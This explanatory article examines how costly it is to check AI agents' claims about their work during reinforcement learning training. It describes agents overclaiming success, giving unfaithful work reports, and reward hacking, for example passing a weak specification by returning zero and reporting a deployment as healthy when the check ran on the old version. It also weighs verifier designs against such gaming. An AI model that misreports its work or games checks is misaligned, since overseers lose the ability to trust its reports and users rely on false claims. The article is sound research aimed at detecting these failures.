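# What it costs to check an AI agent's claims, and which claims to check during training

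## What a claim costs to make and what it costs to check

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files and calls web services, then uses the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hundreds of steps. When it stops, it usually writes a message about what it did and what is now true, such as that the tests pass, the customer has her refund, or the nightly backup works. This message is the agent's report, and each checkable statement in it is a claim.

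Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and a scoring program gives each complete attempt, called a rollout, a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely. Only the reward determines which behaviour is reinforced, even if it doesn't match what the designer hoped to reward. The tasks, the tools and the scoring program together form the training environment.

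This becomes a problem once the reward depends on what the agent reports. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, gives the example of a travel agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", when the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for that sentence and 0 for admitting failure, and the agent manages the booking in 40% of its rollouts. Honest reporting then earns 0.4 on average, while writing the sentence every time earns 1. Training will push the agent towards always writing the sentence, without making it better at booking flights. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by satisfying a check without doing what the check is meant to verify.

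False reports are common enough in ordinary use to be a practical worry. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports, and three or more in 57 reports. They did not show that training caused this, but they cite a case where it plausibly would. A model that simulated environments for agents learned to insert assurances of success into its outputs, which raised its scores from a judge model without making its predictions more accurate. In another experiment they cite, however, stock persuasive answers with no task content won less than 1% of comparisons. How much an agent gains from empty assurances therefore depends on the judge, and a designer has to test for it.

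An agent's report of work or success that its own record does not support is usually called an overclaim. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now cover overclaiming in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. An environment that rewards reported success therefore has to check the reports, but some checks take far more work than others.

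### Three gaps with one name

People often use "generation-verification gap" to mean the difference in difficulty between producing something and checking it. The phrase refers to three different quantities, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

Some problems are harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Solving a sudoku requires trying candidates against many constraints, while checking a filled grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Similarly, factoring a large number is hard, but multiplying the factors to check the answer is easy. This difference comes from the problem itself and doesn't depend on who does the solving or checking.

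Then there is a gap within a model, or between a pair of models. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the improvement that comes from filtering a model's outputs by a model's own judgement of them:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers and J(f) is its average true score on the task. The verifier g gives each answer an estimated score û_g, and the function w turns that estimate into a weight, in the simplest case 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The expression f[w(û_g)] is the generator's output after reweighting. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures what the model gains by checking itself. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 attempts right, then keeps the 50 it judges correct, of which 25 are. Its accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

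Even when a problem is much easier to check than to solve, a model may not be much better at checking answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues gave language models 288 small (4×4) sudoku puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 8.82% of them unaided and gained another 16.99 points by filtering its own answers, roughly tripling its accuracy. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, although the check is easy in principle. On trivia questions, even the largest version answered 41.45% correctly and gained less than one point from filtering, because rereading its own answer doesn't give a model a fact it lacks. These are 2024 models without further training, so the numbers are dated, but the definition is still useful. The trivia result is useful too, because a judge model that reads only an agent's report is in much the same position.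 It can assess whether the report sounds right, but it has no new information about what happened.

Song and colleagues found that, for a fixed verifier, the gap shrinks as the generator gets more capable. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, and likewise found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. Training an agent against a fixed checker makes the generator stronger while the verifier stays the same.

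For reports, the gap that matters most is between the effort of making a claim and the effort of checking it. Let s be the effort of writing the claim, which is only a few words; w the effort of doing the work that would make it true, which may take minutes or days; and c the effort of checking it, which can range from almost nothing to more than w. An agent that makes the claim without doing the work saves w, and a designer who wants to check the claim spends c.

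For a sudoku, s and w can't be separated, because nobody can write down a correct grid without having found the solution. The finished grid also contains everything needed to check it. But the sentence "The backup works" is the same whether or not the backup works, so reading it more carefully doesn't help. The log of the agent's actions may show that the backup command finished without an error, but the backup can still fail to restore. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds into its checking system the rule that the record of what an agent did can neither confirm nor refute a requirement about the state it delivered.

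The cases that Yang and colleagues collected show how widely c can vary. One agent reported that a list of pending to-dos had grown from 6 to 14, but a directory listing showed 10. Another agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it against a stand-in for the real service in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the program would start without hanging. Checking that claim required starting the program, which hung. For a further 56 of the 395 disputed claims, the researchers could not work out the true state from the records, so no amount of log reading would have settled them.

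Dealing with a claim that nobody checked first also takes substantial time. Once a user challenged a claim, the recorded handling took an average of 12.71 minutes and about 35 tool calls, though the median time was under six minutes. That time includes repairing the work as well as examining the claim, so it is a better estimate of the time lost to a false claim that wasn't caught earlier than of the time needed for a check.

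For some ways of checking, the cost of the check, c, can exceed the cost of the work, w. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compared checking strategies for coding agents on 500 software tasks. When the agent's own model checked every step, the total cost was 3.35 times that of the unchecked run for one model and 3.99 times for another. The agents took fewer steps under checking, so the checks must have cost more than twice as much as the work. The share of tasks solved barely changed. These experiments tested step-by-step checks, not checks on finished reports, and checking only selected steps cost far less.

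### Wei's case for the easy-to-check task

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) makes the best-known argument that the difference between solving and checking should guide training. Wei, an AI researcher, sorts tasks by how hard they are to solve compared with how hard they are to check. Some, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. For other tasks, the two are close to equal. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own.

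Some tasks have the opposite asymmetry, and checking an answer takes more work than producing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one line, but learning whether it is good for people would take years. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, which the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini coined in 2013. It is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it describes the relation between c and s fairly well.

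Wei's examples differ in what they count as generation, though. He compares checking a sudoku with solving it, but he compares fact-checking an essay with writing it, and a writer who had researched every statement properly might well have spent longer than the fact-checker. Both comparisons apply to an agent's claim. Nearly every check seems to take a lot of effort compared with writing the sentence, but many seem to take little compared with the work behind it. The first comparison explains why unsupported claims are tempting, and a designer can use the second to judge whether checking is practical.

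Wei uses the asymmetry to derive what he calls the verifier's law, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is (objective truth), a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality (low noise), and solutions can be ranked by degree rather than only passed or failed. He argues that these properties help mostly by speeding up learning, because a model can take many training steps and get a lot of signal from each. He adds that designers can make a task easier to verify by preparing answer keys or tests in advance.

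Applied to single claims in a report, the first four properties come apart quickly:

| Property | "I ran the test suite" | "The nightly backup restores" | "The cache caused the slowdown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes, given a definition of "restores" | Experts may disagree |
| Seconds to check | Yes, from the log | No, someone must rebuild a system | No, it needs experiments that isolate the cause |
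| Many checks at once | Yes | Only with spare systems | Only with spare experts |
| Low noise | Yes, if the log is complete | Yes, if the test uses real data | Often not |

The remaining property is less of an obstacle, because a report can be scored by the share of its claims that are true, even though each claim is either true or false. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results in this way.

Wei's evidence for the law is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. But he also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks are a selected sample. They can show that checkable tasks get solved, but they show little about other tasks. The law also doesn't cover whether a verifier holds up when a generator trains against it, which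 matters a great deal for reports. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, require a good verifier to do this, as well as to be sound and use few resources. A check can track quality closely on today's reports and stop doing so once an agent has learned over thousands of rollouts what passes. For coding agents, the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, say that reliable checking has become the harder part of the problem.

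### Wentworth's objection and the reply to it

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one. He observes that many people get this intuition from a famous question in computer science, whether P equals NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most experts believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, which would make checking them easier than solving them. Wentworth notes that this claim is much less impressive once it is limited to problems picked for being easy to check.

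His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Generating such a program is trivial, but verification is uncomputable because no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

One commenter replies that this proves less than it seems to. Someone who asks for a program that halts and gets an inscrutable one can ask for another. They don't need to be able to judge every possible program, only to receive one that obviously halts, and there are many of those. The commenter compares this to asking for a pile of sand taller than six inches. If the pile is so close to six inches that it is hard to measure, the requester can ask for a taller one. Another commenter adds that the generator should supply a proof with the program, and that the requester can send back any pair whose proof is too hard to check.

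A third example from the thread, about semiprimes (products of two primes), shows how much easier the proof makes checking. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recognising a large semiprime without its factors is very hard. If the person who made the number also provides the factors, the check is easy.

The thread has two good answers to this. The first is that asking again works for borderline cases, but an adversarial generator, one that optimises against the checker, will search for outputs that seem clearly fine and are not. An agent in training fits that description even if it has no intent to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces whatever passes the check. The second answer concerns claims of absence. It's usually easy to confirm that a specific reported bug exists, but much harder to confirm that no bugs remain, and fixing reported bugs one after another doesn't show that none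 are left.

Agents' reports contain many universal claims, such as that every caller was updated, all fields were migrated, or nothing else was affected. Yang and colleagues classified 339 disputed claims, and the largest group, with 110, overstated completeness. One agent changed a form, passed a build and reported that all changes were in place, but a separate set of controls on the same page still had the old text boxes. That one counterexample refuted the claim, whereas confirming it would have required checking every control on the page.

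### Can an environment send a claim back?

The "try again" reply suggests a simple training policy of giving no credit to claims that the environment can't check. A very similar policy works for formally verified code. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models to write programs together with the material that lets an automatic verifier prove them correct for all inputs. The verifier splits a proof into obligations, and the reward is the weighted share that the candidate satisfies, so unproved obligations add nothing to the reward. A separate audit rejects candidates that alter the specification or assume what they were supposed to prove. On one benchmark, DafnyBench, the share of held-out code-generation problems that passed the verifier rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

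Little is lost there if the verifier rejects a correct but obscure program, since a plainer one would do just as well. A formal specification defines beforehand what must be true of the program, and the model can choose, among many correct programs, one that it can prove correct.

An agent writing a report has much less of that freedom. It can choose its words, but it can't change what happened. If it moved a customer database, the user wants to know whether the old invoices survived, and no fact that's easier to check would serve equally well. The agent can sometimes produce the evidence itself by running the restore and keeping the output. The reply then largely holds, though the restore still takes resources. For a cause that nobody has isolated, or a risk that may show up next month, no such evidence exists when the agent writes its report.

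Refusing every hard-to-check claim throws away true ones too, and a rough calculation shows when that is still the better policy. Let p be the share of these claims that are true, v the value of a true claim to the reader, and L the harm done by a false one. Accepting a claim unchecked is worth pv − (1 − p)L on average, and refusing it is worth zero, so refusal is better only when L/v exceeds p/(1 − p). Yang and colleagues' detection results imply that about one claim in five in their sample was unfaithful. If p is 0.8, refusing every such claim is better only if a false claim does more than four times as much harm as a true one does good.

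A false claim that "the backup works" may well do that much harm, but a false remark about which file holds the relevant setting probably would not. The one-in-five figure comes only from claims that the annotators could settle, so the truth rate among the hardest claims is unknown and could be much lower.

Strict refusal also rejects some well-supported claims. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that an installation command had generated a particular file. The file had been absent before, and the command had succeeded in that folder, but their automatic detector flagged the claim because nobody had looked at the file afterwards. Rejecting a true claim in this way is a false alarm. A training environment that produced many false alarms would teach the agent to leave such statements out, or to make tool calls for confirmation that no reader needs.

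A designer might worry more about agents leaving out warnings than about them leaving out boasts. A user needs to be told "I suspect the migration dropped some rows, but I had no way to check", yet hardly any environment could easily verify that suspicion. If training refuses credit for every claim it can't check, the warning earns the agent nothing. If it also penalises such claims, the agent gets more reward by staying silent. Reddy M and Karmakar describe a related problem in reasoning, which they call the legibility tax. Requiring checkable formats may exclude valid ideas that are hard to formalise.

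It still isn't safe to accept hard claims on trust. The value of p comes from agents whose training did not reward this particular kind of claim. If an environment starts rewarding hard claims without ever checking them, p will fall, for the same reason that the booking agent learned to write its sentence every time. Sun and colleagues avoid both extremes by letting a claim end up "unverified", which counts as neither a pass nor a refutation. This keeps the verdict accurate but leaves open what reward an unverified claim should earn.

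The commenter who defended "try again" also conceded that delegating work requires only a meaningful probability of catching fraud, not certainty. An environment could then run a resource-intensive check on some of the hard claims, rather than checking or refusing them all, provided that the agent can't tell which claims will be checked and that the penalty for a false claim that is caught exceeds the reward for one that is missed.

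## Splitting a report into claims and naming the evidence each needs

Before an environment can run a resource-intensive check on a few hard claims, it needs a list of the claims in a report and a way to tell which are hard. Take a coding agent with the following task. It must replace the free-text country column in a customer database with a column of standard country codes, without losing any customer's country. It must also find out why customer lookups have become slow, and leave everything alone outside the migrations folder, which holds the scripts that alter the database. When it stops, it writes this report:

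> I ran the migration script and edited only the migrations folder. The new column exists and all tests pass. The missing index caused the slowdown. The backup can be restored, no other service uses the old column, and the design is easy to maintain.

(An index is a lookup structure that lets a database find rows without scanning a whole table.) This made-up report contains eight claims. A judge model could read the agent's whole transcript and return one score, but a designer couldn't learn from that score which of the eight claims the judge had examined. The score also might not separate good work from bad. When Sun and colleagues ran this kind of judge on 180 attempts at command-line tasks, 139 of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so differences of a few hundredths often decided which attempt ranked first.

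The designer can instead split the report into claims before running any check, write down what would make each claim false, and decide what kind of evidence could show that it is false. Separately, the designer works out from the task text what the agent had to achieve.

### Splitting before checking

Sun and colleagues' checking system, Agent-as-a-Verifier, uses a language model called the extractor to turn the task, the log and the agent's final answer into a graph of claims. Some entries are single tool calls, which a program copies from the log together with a digest, a short fingerprint that reveals any later change to the data. Others are assertions, which are single statements that could be false. A final entry states the outcome the agent delivered. An arrow from one entry to another means the argument for the second relies on the first. In the migration report, the claim about the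 index should rest on a logged timing of the lookups. If the log contains no timing, the gap is visible before anyone runs a check.

The extractor words each claim before it is checked and never receives the result. If it were given the result of a failed restore test, it could word the claim as "the agent made a backup", which is true despite the failure.

It makes sense to stop splitting a claim when one piece of evidence would settle it. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents whose goals change midway, applies this to claims about sets. If every hotel in an answer has to offer free breakfast, the evaluator writes a separate claim for each hotel. Splitting also preserves partial credit. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but one had received only the supporting import. The report is false as a single claim, but splitting it into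 seven keeps the credit for the places that did get a tooltip.

*FormalJudge* (2026) splits the question of whether an agent deceived its user into 15 yes-or-no facts and gives the model answering each one only the relevant part of the log. Splitting can create duplicate claims. Yang and colleagues merged statements that asserted the same thing about the same state. An environment that rewards the share of true claims needs a similar rule, or an agent could raise its score by repeating the same easy true claim.

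### What would make the claim false

The claim "the new column exists" is false if the database has no such column. It is hard to name an observation that would settle whether "the design is easy to maintain" is true, which suggests that this statement is closer to an opinion. An environment can leave it out, give it to an expert, or replace it with a narrower claim, such as "one command reverses the migration".

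Agent-as-a-Verifier makes this step explicit. For each assertion c, a model writes a list of obligations, which are checkable conditions that together should imply the claim:

φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ⇒ c

Each obligation is labeled with the kind of evidence it needs and whether the task requires or merely recommends it. A critic model then looks for two kinds of counterexample to the list. A case where every obligation is met but the claim is false shows that an obligation is missing, and a case where the claim is true but an obligation is unmet shows that the list is too strict.

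Suppose the conditions for "the backup can be restored" are that the backup file exists and isn't empty. A full-sized file encrypted with a lost key meets both conditions but can't be restored, so the list must also include an actual restore. If the list instead required the restored database to match the live one exactly, a good backup made an hour before the latest orders came in would fail. The critic gets up to four rounds, and if it still objects to a claim's conditions after the last one, the claim stays unverified.

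A claim that something works also needs evidence from the version delivered. "All tests pass" is false if a test fails on the delivered code, even if every test passed before the last edit. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents, and in four of the six unsupported completion reports they vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

### Record evidence and state evidence

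Record evidence comes from the log of the agent's tool calls and their outputs. State evidence comes from a fresh inspection of the files, database or running system.

Some claims have to be checked against the agent's log. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) gives a constructed example in which an address lookup fails for one of several hotels and the agent reports that it retrieved every address. The address it gives for that hotel might be right, but the log shows that the agent never retrieved it. Other claims have to be checked against the state of the system the agent acted on. For example, a database can accept a write command and return success without storing anything, and the log then looks the same as it would after a successful write.

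Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, measured how much each source matters. Their system, SAURON, queries both the log and the final state to judge whether an agent met the criteria in a task's rubric. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On 860 criteria, SAURON scored 0.96 with both sources and 0.81 without the log.

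A checker with access to both the log and the state also has to compare them. On 49 pairs of runs with and without a planted silent write failure, SAURON caught every failure and raised no false alarms. Gandalf, another checker, could inspect the state and had the full log in its input, but it flagged the clean runs slightly more often than the faulty ones. Sanayei and colleagues built SAURON and planted the faults themselves, and all the runs came from one agent model, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

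They also needed to sort criteria by evidence, and found that a model could do it from the wording alone. It labelled each criterion by the hardest evidence it required, and a manual review of 200 labels agreed with 99% of them. This makes the marking step easy to automate. Applied by hand to the migration report, it gives the following:

| Claim | What would make it false | Evidence that settles it |
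|---|---|---|
| Ran the script | The log shows no such call, or one that failed | Record: the logged call and its output |
| Edited only the migrations folder | A file elsewhere changed during the run | State: file fingerprints before and after each tool call |
| The new column exists | The delivered database lacks it | State: a query to that database |
| All tests pass | A test fails on the delivered code | State: a fresh run of the full test suite |
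| The missing index caused the slowdown | Something else accounts for it | State: timed trials on copies that differ only in the index |
| The backup can be restored | The rebuild fails or loses data | State: a restore test |
| No other service uses the old column | One service reads or writes it | State: a search of every service's code and database traffic |
| The design is easy to maintain | No agreed observation | Expert judgement |

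The log alone is enough to settle only one of the eight claims. Some of the state checks take seconds, but others could take a day.

The claim "edited only the migrations folder" needs more evidence than a log of commands, because the text of a command doesn't prove what it did, as Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) point out in *EPISTEME*. A Python script can write files without any word that signals a write, and a delete command aimed at a missing file changes nothing. Their system fingerprints the workspace before and after every call and stores the results where the agent can't reach them. Comparing only the start and end of the run would miss a file that the agent changed and then changed back.

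The system exposed 44 of 49 cheating runs on tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. In all 44, the agent had disclosed the cheat in the reason the system required it to give for each action. Comparing declared actions with actual effects caught three. These figures therefore show little about how well fingerprints would catch false claims about edited files, although the method is well suited to checking such claims.

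The claim about the index needs more than an inspection. If lookups speed up after the index is added, the index helps, but its absence may not have caused the slowdown. The table may have lacked the index for two years and become slow only last week, when something else changed. Yang and colleagues found 25 claims that presented a cause as established without the observations needed to isolate it. In one, an agent blamed an audio component for a silent player. The agent's replacement code built successfully, but neither the code nor later diagnostics showed that the component was at fault.

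To confirm that "no other service uses the old column", a search has to cover every service. SAURON's rules treat an exploratory search with no matches as evidence only about the material searched, and they require claims with "all", "every" or "none" to have evidence for the whole set. An agent that finds no other use of the column in its own project has no evidence about the billing service in another repository. The check has to start from a list of services, and if nobody has that list, the claim can't be confirmed. A claim to have reviewed every file also needs evidence for the whole set.

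### Deriving the acceptance conditions from the task

All eight claims in the migration report could be true even if the new country column were empty for half the customers. The task required the agent to keep each customer's country, but the report doesn't mention this, so a checker that took its conditions only from the report would miss the lost data.

Agent-as-a-Verifier therefore compiles the conditions for the final outcome separately. The model that writes them is given the task text and basic information about the environment before the run, but not the log, the agent's answer, the extracted claims or the finished work. This prevents the agent from narrowing the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".

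Yang and colleagues describe a real database migration that required the same indexes on newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. However, when a table's keys already had a certain form, the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes existed. A condition written from the task text would have included those tables.

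This step can go wrong when a model reads the task too literally. Sun and colleagues' system rejected a correct video-processing program for importing a standard Python module, because the task named three other libraries. SAURON also had 65 disagreements with human graders across 2,586 criteria. In 48 of them, SAURON read the criterion more strictly, and only three were about what the evidence showed. Such strictness would penalise correct work in training, so designers should test the conditions on attempts known to be good before using them in a reward.

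### From checks to a verdict

Once the checks have run, an ordinary program combines the results, and no language model can award a pass. A claim is "verified" if all its obligations hold, and "refuted" if conclusive evidence contradicts an obligation that the task requires. If every check that ran succeeded but some couldn't run in the available environment, the claim is "partial". A crashed check or failed review leaves it "unverified", unless another check has refuted it. Record evidence can't settle an obligation that needs state evidence. The final outcome also stays "unverified" if all its obligations hold but only the log supports them. If it passes on weaker evidence, such as careful reading of the code, it is labeled "supported" instead of "verified".

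Claims also inherit weaknesses from the claims they rely on. With the verdicts ordered refuted < unverified < partial < verified, an intermediate claim c gets

v(c) = min( v_local(c), v(c′) for every claim c′ that c relies on )

where v_local(c) is the verdict from its own checks. If the timings behind the index claim prove false, the index claim falls with them. The final outcome is exempt, because its conditions come from the task. A wrong diagnosis of the slowdown doesn't show that the country codes are wrong.

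Sun and colleagues rank attempts by the verdict on the final outcome and leave intermediate claims out of the ranking. This suits their purpose of picking the best of several attempts, but a false explanation does not lower an attempt's rank. An environment that rewards accurate reports has to score the intermediate claims as well.

SAURON has only two verdicts. If a criterion is still open when the budget runs out, SAURON counts it as unmet and marks it as missing evidence. Two verdicts are easier to turn into a reward, but unless the reward program uses the marker, the agent loses as much reward for a true claim that nobody managed to check as it does for a lie.

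Sun and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded attempts at each. They replayed the commands to rebuild the state each attempt had left behind. For 36 tasks, some attempts had passed the benchmark's own tests and others had failed, so the choice between them mattered. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a passing attempt first for 30 of the 36. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores transcripts, did so for 24 with the same underlying model.

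The advantage is smaller than it first looks. The transcript judge reached about 28 in its best published setup, which used a different model. A task also counted as a success if any attempt ranked first had passed, even when several tied. This favours a method with only a few possible verdicts, because it produces more ties. Agent-as-a-Verifier also used far more computation, taking tens of minutes to check an attempt that had taken about three minutes to produce, while the transcript judge took seconds per comparison.

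In two of its six failures, the system misread a clause of the task and rejected the only passing attempt. In two others, it couldn't run the decisive check. In the remaining two, it checked a bad result against the agent's own output and accepted it. One of these was a database recovery, where the system treated the agent's repaired database as the correct data. A stronger model made the same mistake. State evidence therefore needs a reference that the agent didn't produce. For the migration, that means comparing the new country codes with a copy of the table saved before the run, not with a summary file the agent wrote.

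The approach can also catch failures that a benchmark misses. One task asked for a fast program to compute the dominant eigenvector of small matrices, and an agent's program had passed the official tests. After trying 4,083 matrices, the system found one for which the program's answer failed the condition stated in the task. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, though a numerical bug that the tests didn't cover would look much the same. The agent had found a failure of this kind in a later stress test of its own but delivered the code anyway.

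### Real actions and the outcomes claimed for them

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent. The agent had misreported its work in 22.58% of them. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes became rarer overall. The growth wasn't statistically significant within either of the two types of interface they studied, so part of it may reflect a change in which tools developers used.

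Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these annotations and kept the claims that a user had challenged and that the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 of them into eleven subtypes under four headings: overstated success (69.3%), misreported observations (13.3%), faulty technical explanations (12.4%) and evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version (8.3%). The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fall under more than one heading. They probably overrepresent failures that users can see for themselves, since users complain sooner about a program that still hangs than about a wrong explanation of why it hung. The shares also can't be applied directly to the 37.24% of sampled reports with at least one unfaithful claim, because those reports come from a separate sample that didn't depend on user complaints.

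Overstated success includes 110 claims of false completeness and 71 claims about conditions that the work didn't handle. In another 56, the agent treated a real edit or a limited test as proof that something larger worked. Many of these reports begin with real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported that it was done, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch. Another pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the older version, which was still live.

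Yang and colleagues locate the problem in this step from a real action to a broader outcome. The falsehood therefore lies in the part of the sentence that takes more effort to check, while the easily checked part tends to be true. A checker that treats "I pushed the fix, so production is healthy" as one claim will find the push in the log and may pass the whole sentence.

The same can happen across a whole report. Suppose the migration agent's backup is corrupt and the billing service still reads the old column. An environment that checks only the first four claims will find them true and give the report full reward. The agent then has no reason to restore the backup or search the other services, and it is rewarded for claiming that it did not need to.

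FaithDetector, an automatic detector built by Yang and colleagues, shows how much a list of known patterns helps and the limits of checking claims against a log. It splits a report into claims and compares each with the log, using their four categories as a guide to what might be wrong. The baseline was the same model, GPT-6 Astra, given the log and simply asked to find unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the baseline. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, while the baseline caught 59.71%, and a larger share of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

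Those figures, like the earlier estimate that one claim in five is unfaithful, cover only claims that human annotators could settle from the records. FaithDetector can flag "the backup can be restored" as unsupported if the log shows no restore, but it can't find out whether the backup works.

Yang and colleagues suggest that agents split their own reports by stating which version they checked, under what conditions, and what remains unverified. The migration agent could write that the backup command finished without errors and that it had not tried a restore. A reward for this has to distinguish careful wording from needless hedging, since an agent could otherwise avoid every false claim by withdrawing the true ones too. Yang and colleagues propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should receive the same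 credit for the task, and the accurate one should get the highest score for reporting.

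## Pricing each check, from a log lookup to a restore test

A program can check "I ran the migration script" by searching a log, but someone has to read the code to judge whether "the design is easy to maintain". To compare checks this different, a designer needs a price that includes the work done before training starts and the time that the training hardware spends waiting. For one claim, that price is

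price per claim = B / N + r + d

Here B is the cost of building the check, and N is the number of claims it will check over its lifetime. The run cost r covers the computing, model calls and human minutes for each use, and d is the cost of the delay the check adds before the reward arrives.

Suppose an engineer spends $500 writing a program that checks claims, using $0.001 of computing per claim and adding no delay. Each check costs $0.051 if the program checks 10,000 claims, nearly all of it for writing the program, and about $5 if it checks only 100.

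Some checks can also damage the system they inspect. Restoring a backup over a live database would erase everything newer than the backup, so the designer has to pay for a spare system to restore it on. Even reading data can interfere with a system. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for agents that operate phones, desktops and websites through the screen. Reading a phone's clipboard disturbs what is on the screen, so the checker does this last. It also accepts only a fixed list of reading commands, and it compares fingerprints of the stored data before and after to confirm that the inspection changed nothing. In the phone tests, every check started from a saved copy of the phone's final state, which took about 15 seconds to load.

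### Building the check

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use training environments for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Several gave a range of $200 to $2,000 per task, which includes the instructions and the grader that scores each attempt. Simulated software costs extra. A copy of a website sells for around $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack at about $300,000. These prices cover more than the checks, so they overstate B for any single claim. But part of the money pays for making the grader hard to cheat, which one founder said takes many rounds of revision.

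The effect on the price per claim depends heavily on N. A training run of 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt, produces 1,024,000 rollouts. If the prompts come from a pool of 1,000 tasks, the agent attempts each task 1,024 times, and the purchase price adds $0.20 to $1.95 per rollout. If every prompt is a new task, the agent attempts each task only 16 times, and the purchase price adds $12.50 to $125 per rollout. A $300,000 Slack replica shared by the whole run would add $0.29 per rollout.

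A check that runs automatically can still need a lot of human work beforehand. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that proves whether code meets its written specification. One training run made an estimated 199,662 verifier calls, and no human had to judge the answers. The verifier worked correctly, but the specification for one task required only a non-negative result, so the model passed by returning zero.

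Tan then used another model to rate the tasks in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334. B includes that rating and any work on the specifications. Writing specifications can be very slow. Tan cites a mathematics project in which a team of experts took a month to translate the statement of one theorem into a form a proof checker could read.

Designers can also move work from r to B. VeriCUA takes about 100 seconds to inspect one finished phone task. It spends about half of that writing small checking programs for the task, about a third judging what they return, and under ten seconds looking around the phone and running the read commands. A designer could instead write a checking program once and reuse it for all 16 attempts at a prompt. The writing would then take about 3 seconds per attempt instead of 50, cutting the total to a little over 50 seconds. This only works if the program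 accepts every valid way of doing the task, because one written around the first attempt might reject a different but correct solution.

### Running it

The resources a check uses are mostly measured in seconds and model tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so converting them to dollars requires assumptions. The calculations below assume $0.10 for an hour on a small worker machine, $1 per million tokens, and $100 for an hour of an expert's time. Real prices vary widely, so designers should substitute their own.

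A check that sends one command to the agent's workspace takes very little time. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to fix bugs in Python projects and timed each stage. A command took about 0.2 seconds on average, including sending it and getting the result back. Searching a log that is already in memory should be faster.

Computing the test-based reward took 15 to 16 seconds per rollout in containers, the isolated software environments that most coding agents are trained in, and 10 to 11 seconds in the lighter sandbox that Yuan and colleagues built. Preparing the environment took longer, about 90 seconds for a container and 23 for the lighter sandbox. An agent could change its own environment so that the tests pass, so a careful checker may want to rerun them in a clean copy. Preparing the copy and running the tests takes about 106 seconds in a container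 and 34 in the lighter sandbox. A large company's test suite could easily take much longer to run than these projects' suites.

An agentic verifier is a second agent that inspects the result with tools before it gives a verdict, so each check involves many model calls. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that judges code changes without running them. It writes two to four questions about the change, and sub-agents search the code for the answers in parallel, one per question. Across 7,680 training rollouts, the coding agent's attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and calculating the reward added between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on which of three methods was used. The agentic verifier was the slowest method but took only 7.2% of the total time per rollout.

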